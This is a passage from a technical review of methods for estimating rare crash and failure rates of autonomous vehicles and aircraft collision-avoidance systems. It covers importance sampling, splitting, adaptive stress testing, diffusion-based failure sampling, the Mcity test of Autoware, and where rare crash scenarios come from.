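*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tests a more complete system, with tracking, prediction and control. The tested car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead and has to change lanes. Two slower cars make this harder by also changing lanes, one after 0.6 seconds and the other after 1 second.

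The other cars do the same thing in every run, and only the tested car's perception is random. A statistical model, trained on 65,500 entries from a lidar dataset, imitates a real detector's missed obstacles and position errors. With three obstacles and ten steps per second, there are up to 480 random values in four seconds.

Innes and Ramamoorthy counted violations of four traffic rules rather than crashes. They wrote the rules in a formal language called signal temporal logic and measured danger by how close each run came to breaking a rule. They set the levels as they went. Starting with 250 runs, they discarded the 25 safest in each round, replaced them with copies of the others, and continued until the remaining runs broke the rule.

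They compared this with 250 runs of plain simulation and with importance sampling that learned its test distribution by the cross-entropy method. The reference values come from 100,000 plain runs, and the ± figures give the spread over five repetitions.

| Rule | Reference | Plain, 250 runs | Importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 0.000007 | 0.0088 ± 0.0062 |
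| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0 | $8 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.0015 ± 0.0021 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.0047 ± 0.0034 |
| Don't outpace the left lane | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 ± 0.0018 |

Importance sampling failed badly on all four rules, and a chain of events only four seconds long was enough to make its weights useless. For the rule against holding up traffic, it produced more and more violations as training went on, while its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suspect it had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely violations.

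Splitting compares much less favourably with plain simulation than the table suggests, because it used more runs. Each round kept nine tenths of the runs, so reaching a probability of 0.0036 took about 53 rounds and 1,300 partial reruns, plus the original 250 runs. With 500 complete runs, plain simulation would have had a standard error of 0.0027, slightly better than splitting's spread of 0.0034. Innes and Ramamoorthy leave a comparison at equal computing effort to future work. Plain simulation is good enough at a few violations per thousand runs, and splitting should be more efficient only for much rarer events.

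Splitting was also least reliable for the rule that was broken most rarely, where its estimate was seven times too high and the spread was five times the estimate. The number of runs discarded per round had a large effect. When it was too low or too high, the method often reached a round in which all the runs were equally far from breaking the rule. The process then stopped because there were no safer runs to discard. Even for the rule against holding up traffic, the spread was about 70 percent of the average, while the formula for independent levels would predict a relative error of about 15 percent.

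### Changing one driver at the moments that matter

Importance sampling can still work on long drives if the tester changes very few of the drivers' decisions. Crashes with only one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5 percent of fatal injuries in US road crashes in 2018. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) cite this figure in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* to argue that a crash depends on only a small part of the traffic, and only briefly. In their *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, nearly all drivers behave naturally nearly all the time, and occasionally one does something dangerous.

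The researchers first took the natural probability of each maneuver from recordings of highway driving around Ann Arbor in dry weather and daylight. Once a second, each simulated driver chooses one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. The probabilities depend on the driver's speed and the distances to nearby cars.

For each nearby driver $j$ and possible action $u$, the program multiplies the natural probability of the action by the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle. It then adds up the results for each driver:

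$$V_j(u) = p(u \mid s)\, P(\text{crash} \mid s, u), \qquad C_j = \sum_u V_j(u).$$

If $C_j$ is zero for every driver, the program changes nothing. Otherwise the moment is critical, and the program makes the driver with the highest $C_j$ more likely to take actions with a high $V_j$. An unlikely action can have a high $V_j$ if it is dangerous enough, but an action that drivers never take has a $V_j$ of zero. The other drivers keep their natural probabilities, so their actions contribute a factor of 1 to the weight.

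Suppose a driver next to the tested vehicle has a natural chance of 1 in 100,000 of cutting in dangerously in the next second, and the program raises it to 1 in 100. If the driver cuts in and causes a crash, the crash has a weight of about 0.001, so it counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the driver stays in lane, the weight rises by only 1 percent. After ten such moments without a dangerous maneuver, the weight is only 1.1. The other drivers' ordinary decisions in the meantime don't change it.

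### When the stand-in drives too cautiously

To calculate the chance of a crash, the program has to predict how the tested vehicle will react. It can't access the vehicle's software, so it uses a simpler driving model as a stand-in. If the stand-in would brake in time where the tested vehicle would not, the program treats that moment as safe and doesn't make the crash more likely.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated overtaking on a highway. They built the environment around a cautious stand-in and used it to test a less cautious vehicle. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the value from plain simulation, because the environment left out dangerous situations that the stand-in could handle. Splitting has a similar weakness when its danger measure does not account for a kind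 of crash.

The researchers solved the problem in their experiment by combining three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. The estimates then agreed with plain simulation for all three vehicles tested. This method needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than plain simulation, and 43 to 46 times fewer once the researchers adjusted the mixture to each vehicle. With the adjusted mixture, one vehicle needed 2.8 million tests instead of 123 million, plus 38,000 to find the mixture. Combining stand-ins is not guaranteed to work, because a vehicle may still fail in situations that all three stand-ins would handle.

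### Dense reinforcement learning

Two years after the first version of the environment, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains in their *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to decide how strongly to tilt the other drivers' behaviour. The network tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to get more of them. The curse of rarity makes it difficult to learn about crashes this way, because almost every step of a drive is uneventful.

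The *dense* version drops the uneventful steps from the training data and joins the critical ones. A step counts as critical if a crash could follow within a short time, such as one second. The estimate used to judge this is deliberately broad, so that borderline steps stay in. The reward at the end of a drive then passes directly from each critical step to the previous one.

The researchers first tried this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The network controlled the eight cars closest to the tested vehicle and received 20 points for a crash and none otherwise. Dense training left out 99.3 percent of the steps, including all steps from 80.5 percent of the drives. It raised the crash rate, while ordinary training on all the data made no progress.

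Measuring risk requires a different reward, because a network that only causes crashes may neglect some failure modes. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for a drive without a crash and a penalty for each crash:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = -I(\mathbf{x})\, w_\pi(\mathbf{x})\, w_b(\mathbf{x}) .$$

Here $w_\pi$ is the drive's importance weight under the distribution the network is learning, and $w_b$ its weight under the distribution that supplies the training drives. The second weight cancels the effect of how the researchers collected the drives, so on average

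$$\mathbb{E}_b[r] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w_\pi^2\, I\big] .$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the term that determines the variance of an importance sampling estimate, so maximising the reward minimises the number of tests needed. The network avoids high penalties by making the kinds of crash that occur naturally common enough that none of them has a large weight.

The training drives have to come from a separate, fixed distribution. When the researchers trained the network on drives it had generated itself, the finished environment underestimated the risk, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, an apparent sign of progress.

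### What "1,000 to 100,000 times faster" means

In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The researchers stopped testing when the margin of error fell to 30 percent of the estimated crash rate. Plain simulation of natural traffic needed 190 million tests to reach that margin, while the trained environment needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. At a roundabout in Germany, plain simulation needed 8.9 million tests and the trained environment 3,760, about 2,400 times fewer. The highway environment also worked for a second vehicle model without retraining and was about 1,000 times faster than plain simulation.

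The range of 1,000 to 100,000 covers these simulations and experiments in which a real car drove among simulated traffic. The University of Michigan's announcement of the study, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), gives both a factor of 1,000 and a 99.99 percent reduction in miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

All of these factors compare the method with plain simulation of natural traffic at equal precision. They don't show how much faster it is than splitting or another form of importance sampling. Like Zhao and colleagues' figures, they also leave out the runs used to find the test distribution, which here are the drives that trained the network.

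The gain is far larger than the 27- to 46-fold reduction in the overtaking study, although both studies used the same 30 percent margin. The scenarios, vehicles and training all differed, so the gap doesn't show how much dense training contributed. Given the overtaking result, testers can't count on a thousandfold gain in every case.

The researchers also checked whether the weights restored the natural crash rate. In the trained environment, 3.2 drives in a thousand ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate, the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact all matched those in natural traffic, within the precision of the comparison. That precision was limited because 234 million drives in natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes. The match rules out a large error in the total crash rate but not a 20 percent error, and it is weaker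 evidence for individual crash types.

The method also worked on drives of up to 25 kilometres, about the length of an average American commute. This is strong evidence that changing only a few decisions keeps the weights usable, since changing every car's decisions throughout such a drive would have made them useless.

### The Mcity Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to test Autoware.Universe in their Driving Intelligence Test, the second step of their assessment, which follows the Driver Licensing Test. The tested vehicle drives laps through a simulated copy of Mcity, which has six intersections with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot stretch of main road. The open-source simulator TeraSim controls the other traffic.

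Standard traffic models are unsuitable for simulating these failures because their drivers never crash. TeraSim therefore gives every simulated driver a small chance of overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. The researchers adjusted these chances to match five years of crash data from Michigan. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the data. This close match mainly confirms that the adjustment worked, because it was based on the same data.

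To test Autoware, the program multiplied the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 10 percent at intersections and 1 percent elsewhere. The caps kept the many possible intersection crashes from dominating the test. After about 3,500 laps, the weighted crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate from the Michigan data.

That ratio is approximate. It would be about 1,600 against the national average of 1.9 crashes per million miles that Feng and colleagues used in 2023. But the real difference may be smaller, because the simulated crashes include contacts at less than 5 mph, which human drivers often don't report. With either correction, Autoware would still crash far more often than human drivers.

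A system this immature hardly needs such an elaborate method. At 0.003 crashes per mile, plain simulation would produce a hundred crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the crash rate with a relative error of 10 percent. The method becomes valuable for a vehicle as safe as the average human driver, which would need 33 million miles of plain simulation to reach the same error.

The test also uncovered three faults that the researchers hadn't been looking for:

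- **Getting stuck at a small roundabout.** When another car edged slightly into its path, Autoware planned a way around it, hit an internal error and stayed put. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- **Insisting on the right of way.** Autoware didn't slow down for an aggressive driver entering a roundabout until the other car was already in its path, and this caused several crashes.
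- **Ignoring other drivers' red lights.** While turning left on green, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was approaching a red light. The software that predicts other cars' movements didn't take traffic lights into account.

The testers hadn't known about the last fault, but the developers had already listed it as a limitation in the manual. The first fault wouldn't appear in the crash rate, because the researchers excluded laps in which the vehicle got stuck. A car that stops permanently in a roundabout is still a hazard, so a low crash rate in this test would not be enough to call a vehicle safe.

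The results apply to Autoware.Universe on urban streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. The researchers gave the software the true positions of all objects, so the test covers planning and driving but not perception. They note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, and its crash rate is not evidence about theirs.

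## How do testers find failures that no one has listed?

The Mcity test was meant to measure a crash rate, but it also exposed three faults that the researchers hadn't been looking for. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds the failures. But a tester who only wants to find faults can search for them directly.

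### From any failure to the likeliest one

Falsification treats the search for a failure as an optimisation problem. The tester picks a surrogate safety measure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles during a cut-in, and a program varies the gap, speeds and timing to reduce that distance. The program keeps changes that bring the vehicles closer together, discards most others, and stops when it finds a collision of any kind.

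The trouble is that some collision is nearly always within reach. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve across the line at the last moment. They therefore look for the most probable failure. Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's next step or a sensor error, and $s_t$ the state of the simulation. The goal is

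$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \qquad \text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances while the system under test responds to them. The program receives a reward at every step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

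Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. The bonus has to be large enough for an improbable failure to score better than a safe run. Among the failures, the most probable one scores highest, because adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities. For example, if a run has ten disturbances with a probability of 10 percent each, the logarithms add up to −23. If nine have a probability of 90 percent and one has a probability of one in a million, they add up to −14.8. The second run scores higher despite its one freak event, as it should, because it is almost 4,000 times as probable.

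The reward does not increase with the severity of a failure, so a tester who cares most about grave harm has to define failure more narrowly, for instance as a collision above a certain speed.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. That limit applies to each failure separately, so a thousand less likely failures can still add up to a greater risk. They also warn that the method requires accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the search can get stuck on a locally best answer, so the failure it finds may not be the most likely one overall.

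### Near-collisions with ACAS X

The method comes from tests of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of converging aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS. Lee and several of his colleagues were on the validation team, but they received the prototypes as compiled software and couldn't read its internal state.

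They solved this problem by letting the learning program choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the simulated pilots flew. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, the program could replay an encounter up to a promising moment and then try a different continuation, without access to the software's memory.

A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The researchers searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18. Plain simulation with the same computing time found none. In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the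 other aircraft, towards it. The results don't show whether the search missed near-collisions in the other 82 encounters or there were none to find.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend. All three then received the same instruction and drew closer without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and its developers already knew that this could fail with three.

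The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, rewarding the program for a failure in one but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. ACAS X sometimes warned pilots later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. This kind of comparison can also test software updates by finding situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. The comparison doesn't measure how much safer one system is. In large simulations of aircraft encounters, which do measure this, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 percent.

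### Generating different kinds of failure

A program that maximises a reward tends to repeat whatever earned it. Suppose a controller keeps a pendulum upright and the program tries to knock it over. If the program first learns to push the pendulum to the left, it can keep earning the reward without trying the right. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tests a method called DiFS on five problems, including the pendulum. DiFS aims to sample from the ideal test distribution for importance sampling, which contains only failures, in their natural proportions.

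DiFS generates a series of disturbances using a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing a little noise at a time. Diffusion models are best known for generating images.

1. The tester draws disturbances from the nominal distribution, simulates them and records how close each run came to failure.
2. The tester sets a cut-off that keeps the worst runs, such as the worst 30 or 50 percent, and trains the model on them.
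3. The model generates new disturbances for levels of danger between the cut-off and an actual failure. The simulator shows how dangerous they really are.
4. The tester tightens the cut-off, retrains the model on all the runs so far that meet it, and repeats the process until only failures do.

The cross-entropy method works similarly, but the tester must choose a family of distributions in advance, and a simple family may not fit several separate failure modes. Delecki and colleagues report that DiFS reproduced the true mix of failures better than the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing. They had to find the true mix by plain simulation. For a simulated moon lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings, this took two billion runs and 520 days of computing, while DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*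 (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model trained to generate failures at a four-way intersection from any starting position of the traffic.

Even a diffusion model can miss a failure mode if none of the early runs comes near it. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reserve a share of their runs for ordinary random draws, a safeguard also used in importance sampling. They state that this guarantees complete coverage of the failures, though the guarantee requires unlimited testing.

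### The search on a commercial truck planner

Most demonstrations of these methods used simple research controllers. Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to an automated truck's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. Their July 2026 study, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, was a collaboration between Stanford University and the truck developer Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the search alters where the truck perceives the car to be.

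The researchers didn't measure the errors of a real sensor. They assumed normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance:

$$\sigma_x = 1 + 0.02\,x, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.2 + 0.00625\,y .$$

Here $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ the distance across it. For a car 50 metres ahead in the same lane, the standard deviation is 2 metres lengthwise and 0.2 metres sideways. Warner and colleagues treat these values as a requirement for the sensors. They argue that a sensor that meets it makes errors no larger than these, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

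This argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model treats each moment's error as independent, so the probability of ten errors in a row, each more than one standard deviation to the left, is about one in 100 million. If a real sensor's error in placing a car persists for all ten steps, the probability of such a run is closer to one in six. A sensor could therefore meet the requirement and still produce long, one-sided errors far more often than the model assumes.

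| | Plain simulation | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% (nine runs) |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing produced collisions with little computation, but they all followed a similar pattern, so they may all reflect a single weakness. They also required very improbable errors. If the log-probabilities are natural logarithms, typical errors from adaptive stress testing are less likely than those from DiFS by a factor with about 600 digits. This comparison is rough because runs of different lengths have different totals, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The DiFS collisions were more varied and far more plausible under the assumed noise,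 but nine collisions are too few to show how many kinds of failure the planner has.

Both methods found collisions where plain simulation found none, which is good evidence that they work on mature software. A simple driver model that researchers often use in such tests collided in 40.1 percent of plain simulation runs, so finding collisions with that model would have shown little about whether the methods work on the commercial planner.

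### Why none of these percentages is a crash rate

The 94.6 percent collision rate measures how well the learning program was trained to cause collisions. In preliminary trials, changing the training settings moved this rate between 3 and 100 percent, even though the planner, and so the truck's safety, stayed the same. For example, reducing the penalty for a safe run from 10,000 to 500 cut the collision rate from 96 to 45 percent and made the errors more probable.

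The 3.1 percent is the share of the diffusion model's output that caused a collision. A better-trained model would raise that share without any change to the truck. Converting it to a failure probability would require importance weights, which the study doesn't apply.

Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.15 percent per cut-in. If a truck met one such cut-in every 50 miles and its sensors were as poor as the model assumes, it could have a collision every 33,000 miles. Real sensors may be much better and most cut-ins may be much easier, but the study didn't measure either.

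### Diagnosing the failures

Engineers can't tell what to repair from a list of 300 collisions, so Warner and colleagues looked for shared patterns with *principal component analysis*, a statistical technique that describes a large set of data as combinations of a few basic patterns. For each collision found by adaptive stress testing, they had a series of position errors over time. The technique finds the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the differences between these series, then the one that accounts for the largest share of what remains, and so on.

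The sideways errors followed a consistent pattern, while the lengthwise errors varied more. The largest errors came just before impact, which suggests that the planner is most sensitive to errors then. The researchers sorted the patterns into three groups and converted each group back into a typical series of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These series caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried.

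The study concludes that lengthwise errors matter more than sideways errors in a cut-in. The evidence is weak, because a large variation in lengthwise errors among collisions can also mean that the exact error hardly matters. The study also says that a leftward error was necessary for the collision, which suggests that the consistent sideways pattern was at least as important. Replaying each typical series with only its lengthwise or only its sideways errors would settle the question.

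The analysis also exposed a flaw in the search. The learning program often added an unnecessary error to the right before the leftward error that led to the collision. An engineer who studied only one run might have mistaken the rightward error for part of the cause.

### Could the truck have avoided the collisions?

Warner and colleagues checked whether braking could still have prevented each of the nine DiFS collisions. With $d$ for the gap, $v_e$ for the truck's speed and $v_o$ for the car's, the truck needs a deceleration of

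$$\mathrm{DRAC} = \frac{(v_e - v_o)^2}{2d}.$$

In four collisions, the deceleration needed to avoid impact rose above 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck's brakes can deliver, so the researchers classed them as physically unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner.

The required deceleration rises as the gap shrinks, so it can also exceed the limit because the truck brakes too late. On average, it exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds. The truck may have had room to brake earlier in some of the four, so five is best read as the minimum number of planner failures.

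Critics of adversarial search object that it produces crashes that no real driver would cause or no vehicle could avoid, which is a fair objection to several existing programs. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared their own generator, CARS, with two published ones, STRIVE and SafeSim, and with a simple rule-based attacker, Bezier-CAT. They replayed each crash with the attacking car on the same path but replaced the tested vehicle with a model of a careful and competent driver, based on UN Regulation 157. If the model avoided the crash, they attributed the crash to the tested vehicle.

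| Generator | Crashes the careful driver would have avoided | Time steps in which the attacker's motion was implausible |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

To choose the attacker, CARS ranks the surrounding cars at every step by how directly they threaten the tested vehicle, and it switches to another car if that car stays at the top for five steps. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic then generates the attacker's next two seconds of driving, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards collisions. The paper describes the objective as attribution-aware, but the reward formula in its methods section has terms only for approaching and hitting the tested vehicle. The high share of avoidable crashes therefore seems to come from realistic, sustained approaches. The share fell to 45.2 percent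 in a version with a simpler motion model.

The 88.7 percent also depends on the reference driver. Two other driver models gave 79.7 and 97.1 percent, and all three avoided the same 73.8 percent of the crashes. The replay favours the reference driver because the attacker can't adapt and still heads for where the tested vehicle was, so a driver who arrives a moment later may escape by luck. But the reference driver can only brake, so steering might have prevented some of the crashes it fails to avoid. This may partly explain why the share dropped to 57.5 percent at German roundabouts.

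### Controlling how close a scenario comes to being unavoidable

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, build avoidability into the search itself. At every step, their program calculates a score $\sigma$ from the braking distances and the room left for steering. A negative score means that no combination of braking and steering can prevent the collision. A neural network also estimates $\phi$, the risk that the tested vehicle will crash. With $J_\phi$ and $J_\sigma$ for the totals of these scores over a run, in which later steps count less, the attacker's program learns to solve

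$$\max J_\phi \qquad \text{such that} \qquad J_\sigma \ge \varepsilon .$$

If $\sigma$ is below the threshold $\varepsilon$, or will be at the next step, training favours actions that make the collision avoidable again. Otherwise it favours actions that increase the risk. The researchers vary $\varepsilon$ during training to cover a range of distances from the physical limit.

In eight kinds of traffic scenario, 89.3 percent of ScenePilot's runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1 percent for ChatScene, the highest rate among seven other generators. ScenePilot also produced fewer moments in which the crash was already unavoidable, not counting the last 0.8 seconds before impact. The risk and avoidability scores both contributed to the collision rate. When the attacker ran a red light, it was 37 percent with the risk score alone, 75 percent with the avoidability score alone and 93 percent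 with both.

These rates are high partly because the tested vehicles were basic. Their controllers received only four inputs: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning speed and whether a vehicle was ahead. In a separate test with left turns across traffic, three driving systems that were more capable crashed in only 11 to 16 percent of runs, although a fourth crashed in 77 percent.

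Retraining provides the best evidence that most of the crashes were avoidable. Ruan and colleagues trained one of the basic controllers further on ScenePilot's scenarios, then tested it on new routes with scenarios from several generators. Its collision rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 percent, which couldn't have happened if most of the crashes had been unavoidable. Training on ChatScene's scenarios reduced the rate only to 13.4 percent but worked better in the two scenarios with obstacles, so neither generator covered everything.

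The two methods define "avoidable" differently. Ruan and colleagues assume that vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as physics allows, while the careful driver in CARS needs time to react. In the 8-metre cut-in described at the beginning, a vehicle that reacted instantly would have needed only 5.3 metres to avoid the crash, but a careful driver with the same half-second delay and brakes as the tested vehicle would have crashed too. The physical limit is more useful to engineers because it shows how much a faster system could gain. For approval under Regulation 157, the relevant comparison is with a competent driver, so the 8-metre crash would not count against the vehicle.

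## Where do rare scenarios come from, and how is their frequency known?

Every estimate by importance sampling depends on how often traffic produces the situation being tested, and someone has to supply that frequency. Knowing that a careful driver could have avoided a crash doesn't tell a tester how often the situation leading to it occurs. Testers take rare scenarios from five main sources, each biased in a different way.

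| Source | Over-records | Under-records | Frequency it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Situations that human drivers handle badly | Minor crashes; situations that humans handle well | Human crashes per mile |
| Reconstructed fatal crashes | Gross errors such as speeding and drunk driving | Anything short of a death; faults peculiar to software | Fatal crashes in one area over some years |
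| Near misses in fleet data | Places and times in which the fleet already drives | Hazards that the vehicle never noticed | Near misses per mile |
| Hazard analysis by experts | Hazards that experts know or can deduce | Unexpected combinations | None, or a rough guess |
| Generative models | Whatever the training data or the prompts contain most of | Whatever nobody filmed or asked for | None |

### What crash records, fleet logs and experts miss

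The US government estimates that police reports miss about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and about a quarter of those that injure someone. A tester who takes the mix of crashes from police reports therefore understates the ratio of property-damage crashes to injury crashes by nearly half.

A correction factor can repair that, but it is harder to correct for the fact that crash records combine two quantities. Human crashes per mile equal the exposure $w$ multiplied by the chance $q_{\text{human}}$ that a human driver fails. As an invented example, suppose drivers meet a closed freeway lane once every 1,000 miles and crash into the work zone one time in a million. The records would then show one such crash per billion miles, and a tester who relied on them would give closed lanes almost no weight. But an automated vehicle that fails once in 10,000 closures would crash every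 10 million miles, a hundred times as often. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) proposes searching among variations of a recorded crash, which yields more scenarios but still neglects situations that human drivers handle well and automated vehicles may not.

Fleet logs also contain situations that ended well. When Waymo's cars still had trained operators behind the wheel, the company simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the software had stayed in control. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 18 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, and 29 more that occurred only in these simulations. The simulations are more realistic than invented scenarios because everyone's behaviour up to the takeover is real, but a model generates what the other drivers do next. So 29 of the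 47 contacts depend on that model, which Waymo was still refining.

Driving logs are least useful for finding events that the software failed to detect. If a car drives past a closure sign without recognising it, searching the logs for hard braking or short gaps to other vehicles won't find the event.

Experts can list hazards before any vehicle has met them. One common method is *system-theoretic process analysis*, developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts take each command that a system can give and ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, end it too soon or hold it too long. For example, if the command to stay stopped for a police officer ends too soon, a car might stop, lose sight of the officer and drive on. One of Waymo's cars did this in 2026. The analysis costs less than driving, but it doesn't measure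 how often a lorry hides an officer from a car.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes is now mainly of historical interest, because the software it tested is more than five years old. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and kept the 72 that met their criteria, such as involving a passenger vehicle early in the collision.

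Researchers estimated the vehicles' paths and speeds from police files and replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. A car that keeps to the speed limit might arrive late and miss the conflict, so they also needed a way to align the vehicles in the simulation.

| Driver the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
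| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) also reports that the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

The 52 successes in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the software prevented these crashes by not making the original driver's mistake, without urgent evasive maneuvers. The second row is a harder test, but even there, much of the benefit may come from paying attention. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. In 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON avoided ten crashes, made five less severe and failed to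 improve one. Waymo's software did better in every case and removed 93 percent of the serious-injury risk, but NIEON removed 84 percent.

Because the researchers used nearly all the eligible crashes instead of picking interesting ones, the different kinds of fatal crash appear in roughly their natural proportions. The 82 percent success rate in the responding role therefore applies to human fatal crashes in Chandler without importance weights. It can't be converted into a fatality rate for the software, because the sample leaves out all the situations in which no one died.

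### Using real crashes to correct generated ones

Generated crashes can differ from real ones in how they develop and in how often each type appears. In many generators, the attacking car keeps accelerating until it hits the tested vehicle, while real drivers usually brake before impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with CrashSim, published in October.

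CrashSim starts with ordinary city driving from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes lasting 20 seconds each. A model that processes images and text uses the scene and US statistics on crash types to select a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. The program then retrieves a similar real crash from a small library of reconstructed ones. The timing and relative motion of that crash guide a diffusion model as it generates the new scenario, so a few recorded crashes can shape thousands of generated ones.

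In the real crashes, drivers spent 32 percent of the recorded sequence in an emergency response such as braking. In CrashSim's crashes, the share was 12 percent without the library and 22 percent with it, so the real examples closed half of the gap.

To compare the mix of crash types, the researchers used the total variation distance. With $p_k$ for the real share of type $k$ and $q_k$ for the generated share,

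$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| .$$

Across five broad categories, 9.3 percent of the simulated crashes would have to change type to match the real proportions, compared with 28.1 percent without the model that interprets the scene. Some of this agreement is expected because the program receives the real proportions as input. The simulated crashes still include too many lane changes because nuScenes contains many cars in adjacent lanes.

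The generated scenarios separated five driving planners much more clearly than ordinary traffic did. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planner averaged 0.58, compared with 0.08 on nuScenes. This makes the set useful for comparing planners. However, a realistic mix of crashes shows only how common each type is among crashes, not how many uneventful miles separate them, so it is not a nominal distribution. The proportions also come from human drivers. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes at intersections than humans, so a set that copies the human mix will include many tests of crashes that such a system already avoids.

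### The Waymo World Model

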